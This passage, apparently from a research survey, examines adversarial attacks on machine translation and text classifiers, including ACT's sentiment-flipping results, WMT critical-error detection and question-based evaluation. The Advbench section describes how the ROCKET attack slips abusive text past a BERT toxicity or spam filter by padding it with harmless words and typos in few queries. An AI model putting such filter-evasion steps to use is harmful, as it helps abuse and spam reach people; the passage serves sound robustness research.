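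Even so, the checks on source texts and translations together are reasonable evidence that some translations really expressed the wrong sentiment. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had judged both the source text and the translation for each successful attack.

### What 80 French translations can show

Sadrizadeh and colleagues report their own human check in the 2023 preprint of the ACT paper. They randomly chose 80 SST-2 reviews on which the TextFooler version had succeeded against Marian and split the French translations between two surveys, each with three volunteers who spoke French natively or very well. The volunteers labelled each translation positive or negative, and the majority label counted.

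The preprint reports 71.3% agreement between the volunteers' labels and "the ground-truth labels (in the dataset)", or 57 of the 80 translations. It concludes that most translations had the sentiment the classifier predicted, and that the attack had therefore mainly misled the translation model.

Read literally, the figure supports the opposite conclusion. An attack succeeds when the classifier no longer assigns the original label, and SST-2 has only two labels. If the volunteers agreed with the original label on 57 translations, they disagreed with the classifier's label on those 57, which means the classifier misclassified most of the translations. Only 23 translations would have changed sentiment to French readers.

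It is more likely that the wording is a mistake and that 71.3% is the agreement with the classifier, since the preprint's next sentences make sense only if it is. The abstract of the published version repeats the claim about overall meaning and calls the classifier an "oracle", but it doesn't mention the human check, so it doesn't show which reading is correct.

The choice makes a large difference to the estimated share of reviews whose translations changed sentiment for readers:

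| Version of the attack | Reported success rate | If readers agreed with the classifier on 57 of 80 | If they agreed on 23 of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| English label kept | 33.9% | 24.2% | 9.8% |

The second row assumes that readers would have agreed equally often on the stricter version, which nobody tested. The sample is also small. On the favourable reading, the 95% confidence interval for agreement is about 61% to 81%, so roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the successes would be false alarms caused by the classifier.

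Some disagreement is normal, though, and the volunteers did not label any unaltered translations, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with the classifier on those. They also had to choose between positive and negative. One of the attacks on mBART50 produced a French sentence meaning "There is nothing else to do, but there is nothing else to do", which is a terrible translation of a film review but has no obvious sentiment.

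The preprint also reports that the new translations had a chrF of 49.5 against the original ones where the volunteers agreed with the classifier, and 52.1 where they disagreed. Sadrizadeh and colleagues take this to mean that the attack affected the translation model more when readers saw a change of sentiment. The difference is in the expected direction, but 2.6 points on 80 sentences is weak evidence.

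More fundamentally, the volunteers saw only the French. If the attack had made the English review itself negative and Marian had translated it perfectly, they would have agreed with the classifier, and the case would have counted in the attack's favour. On either reading, ACT changed the sentiment that readers saw in some translations, but less often than the 40% success rate implies. The check can't establish how many of those changes were translation errors.

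### Why topic labels change less often

Every attack in the ACT experiments succeeded less often on AG's News than on film reviews. AG's News has four labels while the review datasets have two, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues suggest that having more labels makes the attack harder.

This is not obvious, because an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and with four labels there are three wrong ones. In their own targeted experiment, where the attack had to produce the label "World", it succeeded on only 11.20% of news items, about half the untargeted rate of 22.84%. More labels could still make a task harder in other ways, for example if the classifier learns more detailed differences between texts.

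A better explanation may be that a news item contains many clues to its topic, while the sentiment of a short review can depend on one adjective. The amount of editing fits this. The TextFooler version changed between three and four words in an average SST-2 review (21% of 17 words) and about twelve in an average AG's News item (27.5% of 43 words).

Evidence from ordinary attacks on classifiers is mixed. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, BAE did much worse on AG's News than on MR. But *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) found that the dataset had only a limited effect on average success across twenty classifiers and four datasets, while the choice of attack mattered a good deal. The difference between reviews and news may therefore depend partly on how words are chosen in an attack.

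Comparing more datasets may not settle the question. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) uses datasets with two, four and ten labels, but the two-label texts are IMDB reviews that average 227 words, so length and subject change along with the number of labels. SST-2 and Emotion, two of the datasets in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024), would make a fairer pair for a translation experiment. Both have texts of about 19 words and are about feelings, but SST-2 has two labels and Emotion has six. Merging the AG's News labels into two broad topics would be fairer still, because the texts would stay the same.

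The heavy editing also makes a changed topic label difficult to interpret. In a report about flight cuts at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the attack changed "37 flights" to "37 boeing", which Marian translated into French as 37 "sangliers" (wild boar). The label changed from "Business" to "World", but this mistranslation probably doesn't explain why. The attack had also removed "O'Hare" from the headline and "delay" from the text, and those deletions may have changed the label.

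In another item, about a US military policewoman accused in the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, the attack changed "a set of pretrial hearings" to "a games of pretrial hearings". Marian's translation left out the prison and the accusation, the most important facts in the story, and included "un jeu d'audiences préliminaires", where "jeu" can mean either a set or a game. The label changed from "World" to "Sport", possibly because of "jeu" rather than the omissions. Translating the item again with "set" restored would help to show which caused the change.

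## Which harms do sentiment and topic labels miss, and which tasks reveal them?

Suppose a medicine leaflet contains the sentence "Take 15 mg once a day", and the translation has 50 mg instead. A patient who follows it takes more than three times the right dose. A sentiment classifier labels both sentences neutral and a topic classifier files both under health, so a test that looks for a changed label finds nothing wrong. Other details can go wrong in the same way:

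| Detail | Source text | Translation, in English | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Do not combine with warfarin | Do not combine with aspirin | The patient takes two drugs that interact |
| Negation | Do not crush the tablets | Crush the tablets | A slow-release drug acts all at once |
| Date | Your blood test is on 3 May | Your blood test is on 5 March | The patient misses the test |

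A better classifier would not catch these translation errors, because the labels are already correct. A four-topic classifier should give the same label to two leaflets that differ only in the dose. Sentiment classifiers respond to some negations, such as "not good", but "crush the tablets" expresses no opinion with or without "do not". Attacks such as ACT count only changed labels, so they would never count these errors as successes.

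### Five kinds of critical error

Researchers in quality estimation have tried to list the errors that matter most. Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, describe a contest to detect critical errors, meaning errors that mislead the reader and may have consequences for health, safety, reputation, religion, money or a person's legal position. Specia, in *Critical error categories and examples*, gives the instructions for the translators who marked these errors. There are five categories:

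| Category | Source text | Translation, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | You're a band of brothers | You're a band of bastards |
| Health or safety | Wash your hands | Shake hands |
| Names | LG releases new smartphone | Samsung releases new smartphone |
| Sentiment or negation | Don't buy this product! | Do buy this product! |
| Numbers, dates, times and units | The meeting is at 8am | The meeting is at 8pm |

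Sentiment shares a category with negation and changes of certainty, such as "possibly" becoming "with certainty". Topic is not on the list. The wrong dose fits two categories, numbers and safety.

The instructions are to compare the translation with the source text and ignore whether the content is good or bad in itself. Translating an abusive comment into an equally abusive one is not an error. Neither is changing "0 Celsius" to "32 Fahrenheit", although a program that compared only the digits would flag it as one.

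For the contest, a multilingual Transformer translated English comments by Wikipedia editors into four languages. Three professional translators checked each translation, and it counted as critical if at least two of them marked an error. Competing teams then built systems to detect the critical translations:

| | German | Czech | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations with a critical error | 28% | 17% | 16% | 9% |
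| Best detection score (MCC) | 0.546 | 0.511 | 0.353 | 0.318 |

Critical errors were common even though nobody had attacked the model. But the rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary prose, because the comments came from collections built to study toxic language and contain many names.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is useful when errors are rare. Let TP be the number of errors that a detector flags, FN the errors it misses, FP its false alarms and TN the good translations it leaves alone. Then

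MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 90 of 1,000 translations contain a critical error, and a detector flags 90 translations, of which 34 have one. Its MCC is (34 × 854 − 56 × 56) / (90 × 910), or 0.32, which is about the best result for Japanese. This detector misses 56 of the 90 errors. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a detector that never flags anything would be right 91% of the time, more often than this one (88.8%).

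A team from Imperial College London gave its system extra features showing whether toxicity, sentiment or names differed between the source text and the translation. The system scored 0.498 for German, compared with 0.397 for the organisers' baseline. The team also combined several models, so the features may not account for all of the improvement, but comparing sentiment can evidently serve as one signal among several.

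In the 2022 edition, WMT used news text and planted the errors. The new categories were additions, deletions, names, numbers and changed meaning. A general quality estimation model found only 16% of the affected sentences for English–German and 12% for English–Portuguese. A model trained on errors planted in the same way found 90% for both language pairs. The organisers took the second result as a sign that the task was too easy for such a model. The result is also weak evidence that the model would find errors that were not planted.

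*INVAR-Agri* notes that simple rules find wrong numbers and units with high precision, whereas a strong quality estimation model missed antonyms and removed negations in an adversarial test. Language models can check for all the categories at once, but the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. One prompt in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) lists toxicity, safety, names, and sentiment or negation, but not numbers. It also instructs the model to answer "no error" when uncertain. For a medicine leaflet, the opposite instruction would be safer, since a translator can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

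Test material has become easier to obtain. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) is a set of German translations with planted errors in the original five categories, including 1,000 examples checked by hand. WMT (2026) has also introduced a task on detecting translations with no errors. That is closer to what a hospital has to decide, whether a translation can go out without a human check.

### A greeting that led to an arrest

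Research in this area repeatedly cites a mistranslation in which nobody had altered the text to mislead the translator. A Palestinian wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site translated the greeting as a call to attack, and Israeli police arrested the writer. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) cites a 2017 report by Yotam Berger in the newspaper Haaretz, whose headline gives the translation as "attack them". *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives it as "attack it" and adds that the police feared an attack with a vehicle.

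A sentiment label might well have caught this error, because the translation turned a friendly greeting into a call to attack. In the WMT scheme, it would count as introduced toxicity. The case therefore supports checking sentiment and toxicity, but it doesn't show how often harmful errors change either.

Documented injuries from a wrong dose or date are harder to find. Ki and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Khoong and others, say that even rare errors in translated clinical instructions can put patients at significant risk, but this claim doesn't document an actual injury. Records of such injuries may be scarce partly because a patient who takes the wrong dose may never learn that the translation was to blame.

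Li and colleagues doubt that robustness to attacks is a good proxy for robustness in realistic scenarios, because attacks often produce text that people would hardly ever write. They make exceptions for systems whose errors could be devastating, for systems so widely used that strange inputs are bound to turn up, such as Facebook's translator, and for cases where attackers have a strong motive to look for rare failures.

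### What would a real attacker want?

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers who claim to reveal a security problem should attack a system that protects something, and should pursue the goals of the people who would attack it. Chen and colleagues do not object to sentiment classification when adversarial examples are used to test models on unusual input, explain their decisions or train them better.

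Someone who tries to post abuse on a website that filters comments sees only whether the filter accepts or rejects each comment. Without the filter's probabilities, they can't rank words as TextFooler does. The abuse has to remain readable, but the edits can be as obvious as the writer likes. Hundreds of test submissions per comment would be impractical, and most people who post abuse have no language model to suggest synonyms. Chen and colleagues therefore rank success, preserved malicious meaning and few queries above small edits and good grammar. They add that fluency still matters to some attackers, such as writers of spam and fake news.

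To test attacks under these conditions, they assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets for five tasks:

| Task | Datasets | Texts to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN, SATNews | Satire, hoaxes and propaganda among news articles |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB, CGFake | Unverified or computer-generated product reviews |
| Toxicity | HSOL, Jigsaw2018 | Hateful or offensive tweets, toxic Wikipedia comments |
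| Spam | Enron, SpamAssassin | Unwanted emails |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE, FAS | Confidential matters in emails from the company Enron |

They also wrote a deliberately simple attack, ROCKET. It first adds words that are typical of harmless texts, such as "peace peace peace" after an insult. It then picks words at random and inserts a space or a stray character, or deletes, swaps or replaces a letter, until the classifier changes its decision or the attack reaches its limit. The attacked model was BERT, and every attack could see only its decisions. These are the success rates and average numbers of queries on one dataset per task:

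| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | 0.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 3,967 | 300 |
| Amazon-LB | 9.0% | 43.0% | 38.7% | 1,625 | 219 |
| HSOL | 10.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% | 139 | 19 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 4,336 | 60 |
| EDENCE | 23.9% | 90.3% | 84.5% | 141 | 21 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that ROCKET is superior overall, although BERT-Attack, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions, had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on four. ROCKET's advantages are that it needs far fewer queries and leaves the message intact. Annotators rated how well the altered texts kept their malicious meaning, up to a maximum of 2. On toxic texts, ROCKET scored 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35. Most of BERT-Attack's successes on this task would be useless to someone who wanted to insult a reader,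 because the altered texts were no longer insulting.

TextFooler's success rate ranged from 0.1% to 24% across the ten datasets, far below the 94% that Gidatkar and colleagues reported on film reviews. Hiding the probabilities explains some of the difference, and the nature of the tasks may also contribute. An attack's success rate on sentiment is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would get an email past a spam filter.

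BERT was the only model attacked in the main comparison, annotators checked the meaning for only two of the five tasks, and none of the texts were run through a translator. The argument still applies to translation. A party to a contract might want a clause to disappear from the translation, and a fraudster might want an account number to change. Neither gains anything from a changed topic label. The right limit on their edits depends on who will see them. The source text can look as odd as the attacker likes if the victim reads only the translation, but it has to look normal if a bilingual lawyer compares the two.

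Simple labels have advantages, however. They take almost no compute to check, even in a search that tries over a thousand versions of a sentence, and they make it clear whether an attack succeeded and make results easy to compare. Nobody has an equally convenient measure of harm. Sentiment labels also directly measure what some attackers want, such as a seller who wants bad reviews to read like good ones in translation.

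Labels are clear and comparable because they have few possible values and a known correct answer. Other tasks share these properties but depend on far more of the text.

### Does the translation still work?

A downstream task is something that a person or program does with translated text, such as booking a flight based on it. Sentiment classification is a downstream task for a company that only wants to count satisfied customers, but for nearly everyone else it is a proxy task, meaning one that is easy to score and stands in for the harm they care about.

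Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, used three downstream tasks to test the scores that researchers usually rely on. All three have answers that a program can check:

- In semantic parsing, a model turns a question about flights into a database query. It succeeds if the query returns the same results as the correct one.
- In question answering, a model has to pick out the exact words of a paragraph that answer a question.
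- In dialogue state tracking, a model records what a customer wants, such as a type of food and a town. Every entry has to be right.

Moghe and colleagues tested task models that worked in English. They took texts that professionals had translated from English into other languages and machine-translated them back into English. They kept only texts that the task model had handled correctly in the original English, so a failure on the machine-translated version should be due to the machine translation. In one example, a customer asks in Chinese for Jamaican food in Cambridge. The request is mistranslated as a question about whether Cambridge has a good meal "in Jamaica", and the system looks for restaurants in the wrong country.

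They then asked whether nine metrics could predict these failures. For each metric they chose the cut-off between good and bad translations that worked best on separate development data, and measured the agreement with the actual outcomes by MCC. Here are four of the nine:

| Metric | Semantic parsing | Question answering | Dialogue tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
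| COMET (trained on 0–100 ratings) | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| UniTE (neural) | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |

UniTE's 0.262 was the highest of all 27 results, but Moghe and colleagues describe anything below 0.3 as negligible. A majority vote of the three best metrics for each task hardly helped. Good cut-offs varied so much between languages and tasks that a score was hard to interpret by itself.

One translation of a flight request left out the words "United Airlines", which the booking depends on, but COMET scored it 0.51, above the cut-off of −0.028. A correct translation about flying from Miami to Cleveland scored −0.1 and was counted as bad. Moghe and colleagues examined samples of translations that worked for the task but that COMET had rejected, and found no error in 49% to 73% of them, depending on the task. Often the translation had just used a synonym.

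The tasks were also sensitive to different errors. Dialogue tracking still worked when a polite phrase was lost, but failed when "Leicester" became "Lester". Grammatical mistakes had little effect on parsing but a considerable effect on question answering. A single quality score can't reflect these differences, because the same error can harm some users and not others.

In the sample Moghe and colleagues examined, the task model rather than the translator caused 25% of the errors in parsing, 20% in question answering and 5% in dialogue tracking. The parser failed, for instance, when a translation had "direct" flights instead of "nonstop" ones. They counted partly correct answers as failures, and most of their language pairs combined English with another language that has plenty of digital text. The source texts were themselves translations, which may be easier to translate back than ordinary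 writing. The metrics date from 2022 or earlier, and the language models now used to evaluate translations may do better. The study did not test attacks, but an attacker could use the same tasks, since a wrong database result is as easy to detect as a changed label.

### Asking questions about a translation

Most texts don't come with a database query. For these, a program can write questions about the source text and see whether the translation gives the same answers. AskQE does this for a person who can read the source text but not the translation, such as an English-speaking nurse with a Spanish leaflet:

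1. A language model lists the separate facts in the source text. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, removes facts that contradict the text.
2. Another language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, writes questions about the text using the remaining facts, usually three or four per passage.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. Llama answers every question twice, once from the source text and once from the text that came back.
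5. The program compares the two answers to each question and averages the similarities.

With N questions, source answers aᵢ, answers bᵢ from the text that came back, and a similarity measure D, the score is

AskQE = (D(a₁, b₁) + … + D(a_N, b_N)) / N

D can be exact match, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, or word-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the leaflet reads "Take 15 mg once a day with water", and the questions ask how much to take, how often and with what. Only the first answer changes, from "15 mg" to "50 mg". The two answers share one of their two words, so F1 is 0.5 for that question and 1 for the others, an average of 0.83. Exact match averages 0.67.

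To test the method, Ki and colleagues had GPT-4o plant errors in human translations of English texts about COVID-19 into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. Five kinds of edit were minor: a misspelling, a change of word order, a synonym, a stronger or weaker adjective or adverb, and an added detail that the context already implied. Three were critical: an omission, a change in meaning, and an addition that introduced new meaning. Misspelt translations had the highest average scores (F1 0.815, exact match 0.682), and those with altered meaning had the lowest (F1 0.496, exact match 0.384).

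The leaflet with the wrong dose would therefore get a slightly better F1 score than the average translation with a spelling mistake. The question about the dose revealed the error, but averaging its score with those of the correct answers made the error hard to see. A person who sees the answers side by side is much less likely to overlook it.

Scores were also much closer together on real errors. In BioMQM, a set of biomedical translations in which professionals had marked the mistakes, the average F1 fell only from 0.736 for translations without a significant error to 0.688 for those with a critical one. When Ki and colleagues used the scores to accept or reject translations, decisions based on F1 matched the professionals' 75.8% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the other automatic methods. That lead may mean little, because accepting every translation would probably have done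 almost as well as the best version of AskQE. Ki and colleagues also tried a rule that rejects a translation only if more than a set number of answers differ. With the limit at five, the rule was right 74.2% of the time, though it must have accepted nearly everything, since the average passage had only 3.4 questions.

AskQE also shares the weaknesses of round-trip translation, although Ki and colleagues expect a good backward translator to hide few errors. They kept the backward translation because answers were less reliable when the questions were in English and the text was in another language.

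### Do the questions help people?

The more useful result comes from an experiment with people. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, half of them safe, first without help and then with one of four aids:

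| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions with both answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The question table did significantly better than the highlights and the written assessment, but its lead over the backward translation could be due to chance. People were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although missing a bad one is the more dangerous mistake. The errors were again planted. The participants also played the sender of a text, and a patient who can read only the translation would need a different version of the aid.

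In *Ouvia*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) tested translations by having people answer questions from them. An English speaker read out a request, such as a description of symptoms to a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated it into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker used the translation to answer up to ten questions, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and rated the translation. The English speaker then rated how usable the translation was. Across 1,738 exchanges, the share of correct answers correlated at 0.63 with the usability rating, compared with 0.56 for the checker's rating and 0.42 to 0.49 for the automatic metrics.

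The speakers saw the marked answers before they gave their final ratings, which must have strengthened that correlation. But they also saw the checker's rating, which predicted usability less well. Questions had the largest advantage among the best translations, where most metrics barely separated the usable from the less usable.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest about 91% correct answers as a practical threshold for relying on a system. That allows roughly one wrong answer in a request with ten questions. This is acceptable for a hotel booking, but not if the wrong answer is the name of a drug the speaker is allergic to.

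### Longer texts and multiple choice

Questions are harder to choose for whole paragraphs because a few can't cover everything. In *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) show the language model the competing translations before it writes the questions, so that it can ask about where they differ. On 180 comparisons of translated literary passages, their method agreed with experts' preferences 65.0% of the time with GPT-4o, against 62.2% for COMET, a difference of five comparisons. On a second set of novels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when it listed the errors in a translation than when it wrote and answered questions.

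Multiple-choice questions make the results easier to score because every answer is either right or wrong. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) uses them to test translations of sign language. A language model writes questions about a human reference translation, each with four plausible wrong answers, and further checks remove faulty questions. Longer content gets more questions, from about 3 for a short subtitle to 11 for a long sentence from Wikipedia. The questions keep some of the clarity of a label and cover much more of the content, but they require a reference translation.

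### How the tasks compare

| Task | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | Used under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or topic label | Reversed opinions, drastic changes of subject | Doses, names, dates, many negations | Very low | Yes, on translations, by ACT and by Raina and Gales |
| Security classification (Advbench) | Whether abuse, spam or fake news gets past a filter | Errors that don't affect the filter | Low, plus people to check the meaning | Yes, on English text without translation |
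| Rules for numbers and units | Wrong or missing figures | Negations, names, most other errors | Very low | Not in the WMT tasks |
| Critical-error detection | All five WMT categories, in principle | Many real errors, at the accuracy reached in 2021 | Moderate, but training data needs professional translators | No, only natural or planted errors |
| Parsing and dialogue tracking | Errors that make a program act wrongly | Anything the program doesn't use | Moderate, needs a trained model and known answers | Not by Moghe and colleagues |
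| Questions about the text | Changes to any fact that a question covers | Facts without a question, tone | High, several language-model calls per text | No, only planted or natural errors |

An attack could use questions in much the same way as ACT uses labels. To avoid blaming the model for the attacker's edit, the program should put each question q to the altered source text x′, not the original, and to its translation M(x′), and count an error when

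answer(q, x′) ≠ answer(q, M(x′))

TransFool's change of "Oregon" to "Quebec" would then not count as an error, because both answers would be Quebec. In Wallace and colleagues' cry for help, 102°F doesn't match 22°C, so the program would report a real error if it can convert temperatures.

Asking questions about every candidate in a search requires many answers. A search that tries 1,500 versions of a sentence, with three questions about each, needs 9,000 answers, because both the source text and the translation change every time and each question must be answered from both. Searching with a label or an overlap score and asking questions only about the most promising results would require fewer answers, but the search might discard a translation with a wrong dose at the first stage because the error changes neither the label nor the overlap score enough. For numbers, a simple rule can guide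 the search instead.

A question-based attack would need a second answering model to confirm its successes, just as ACT needed a second classifier, and people would need to check a sample of the reported errors.
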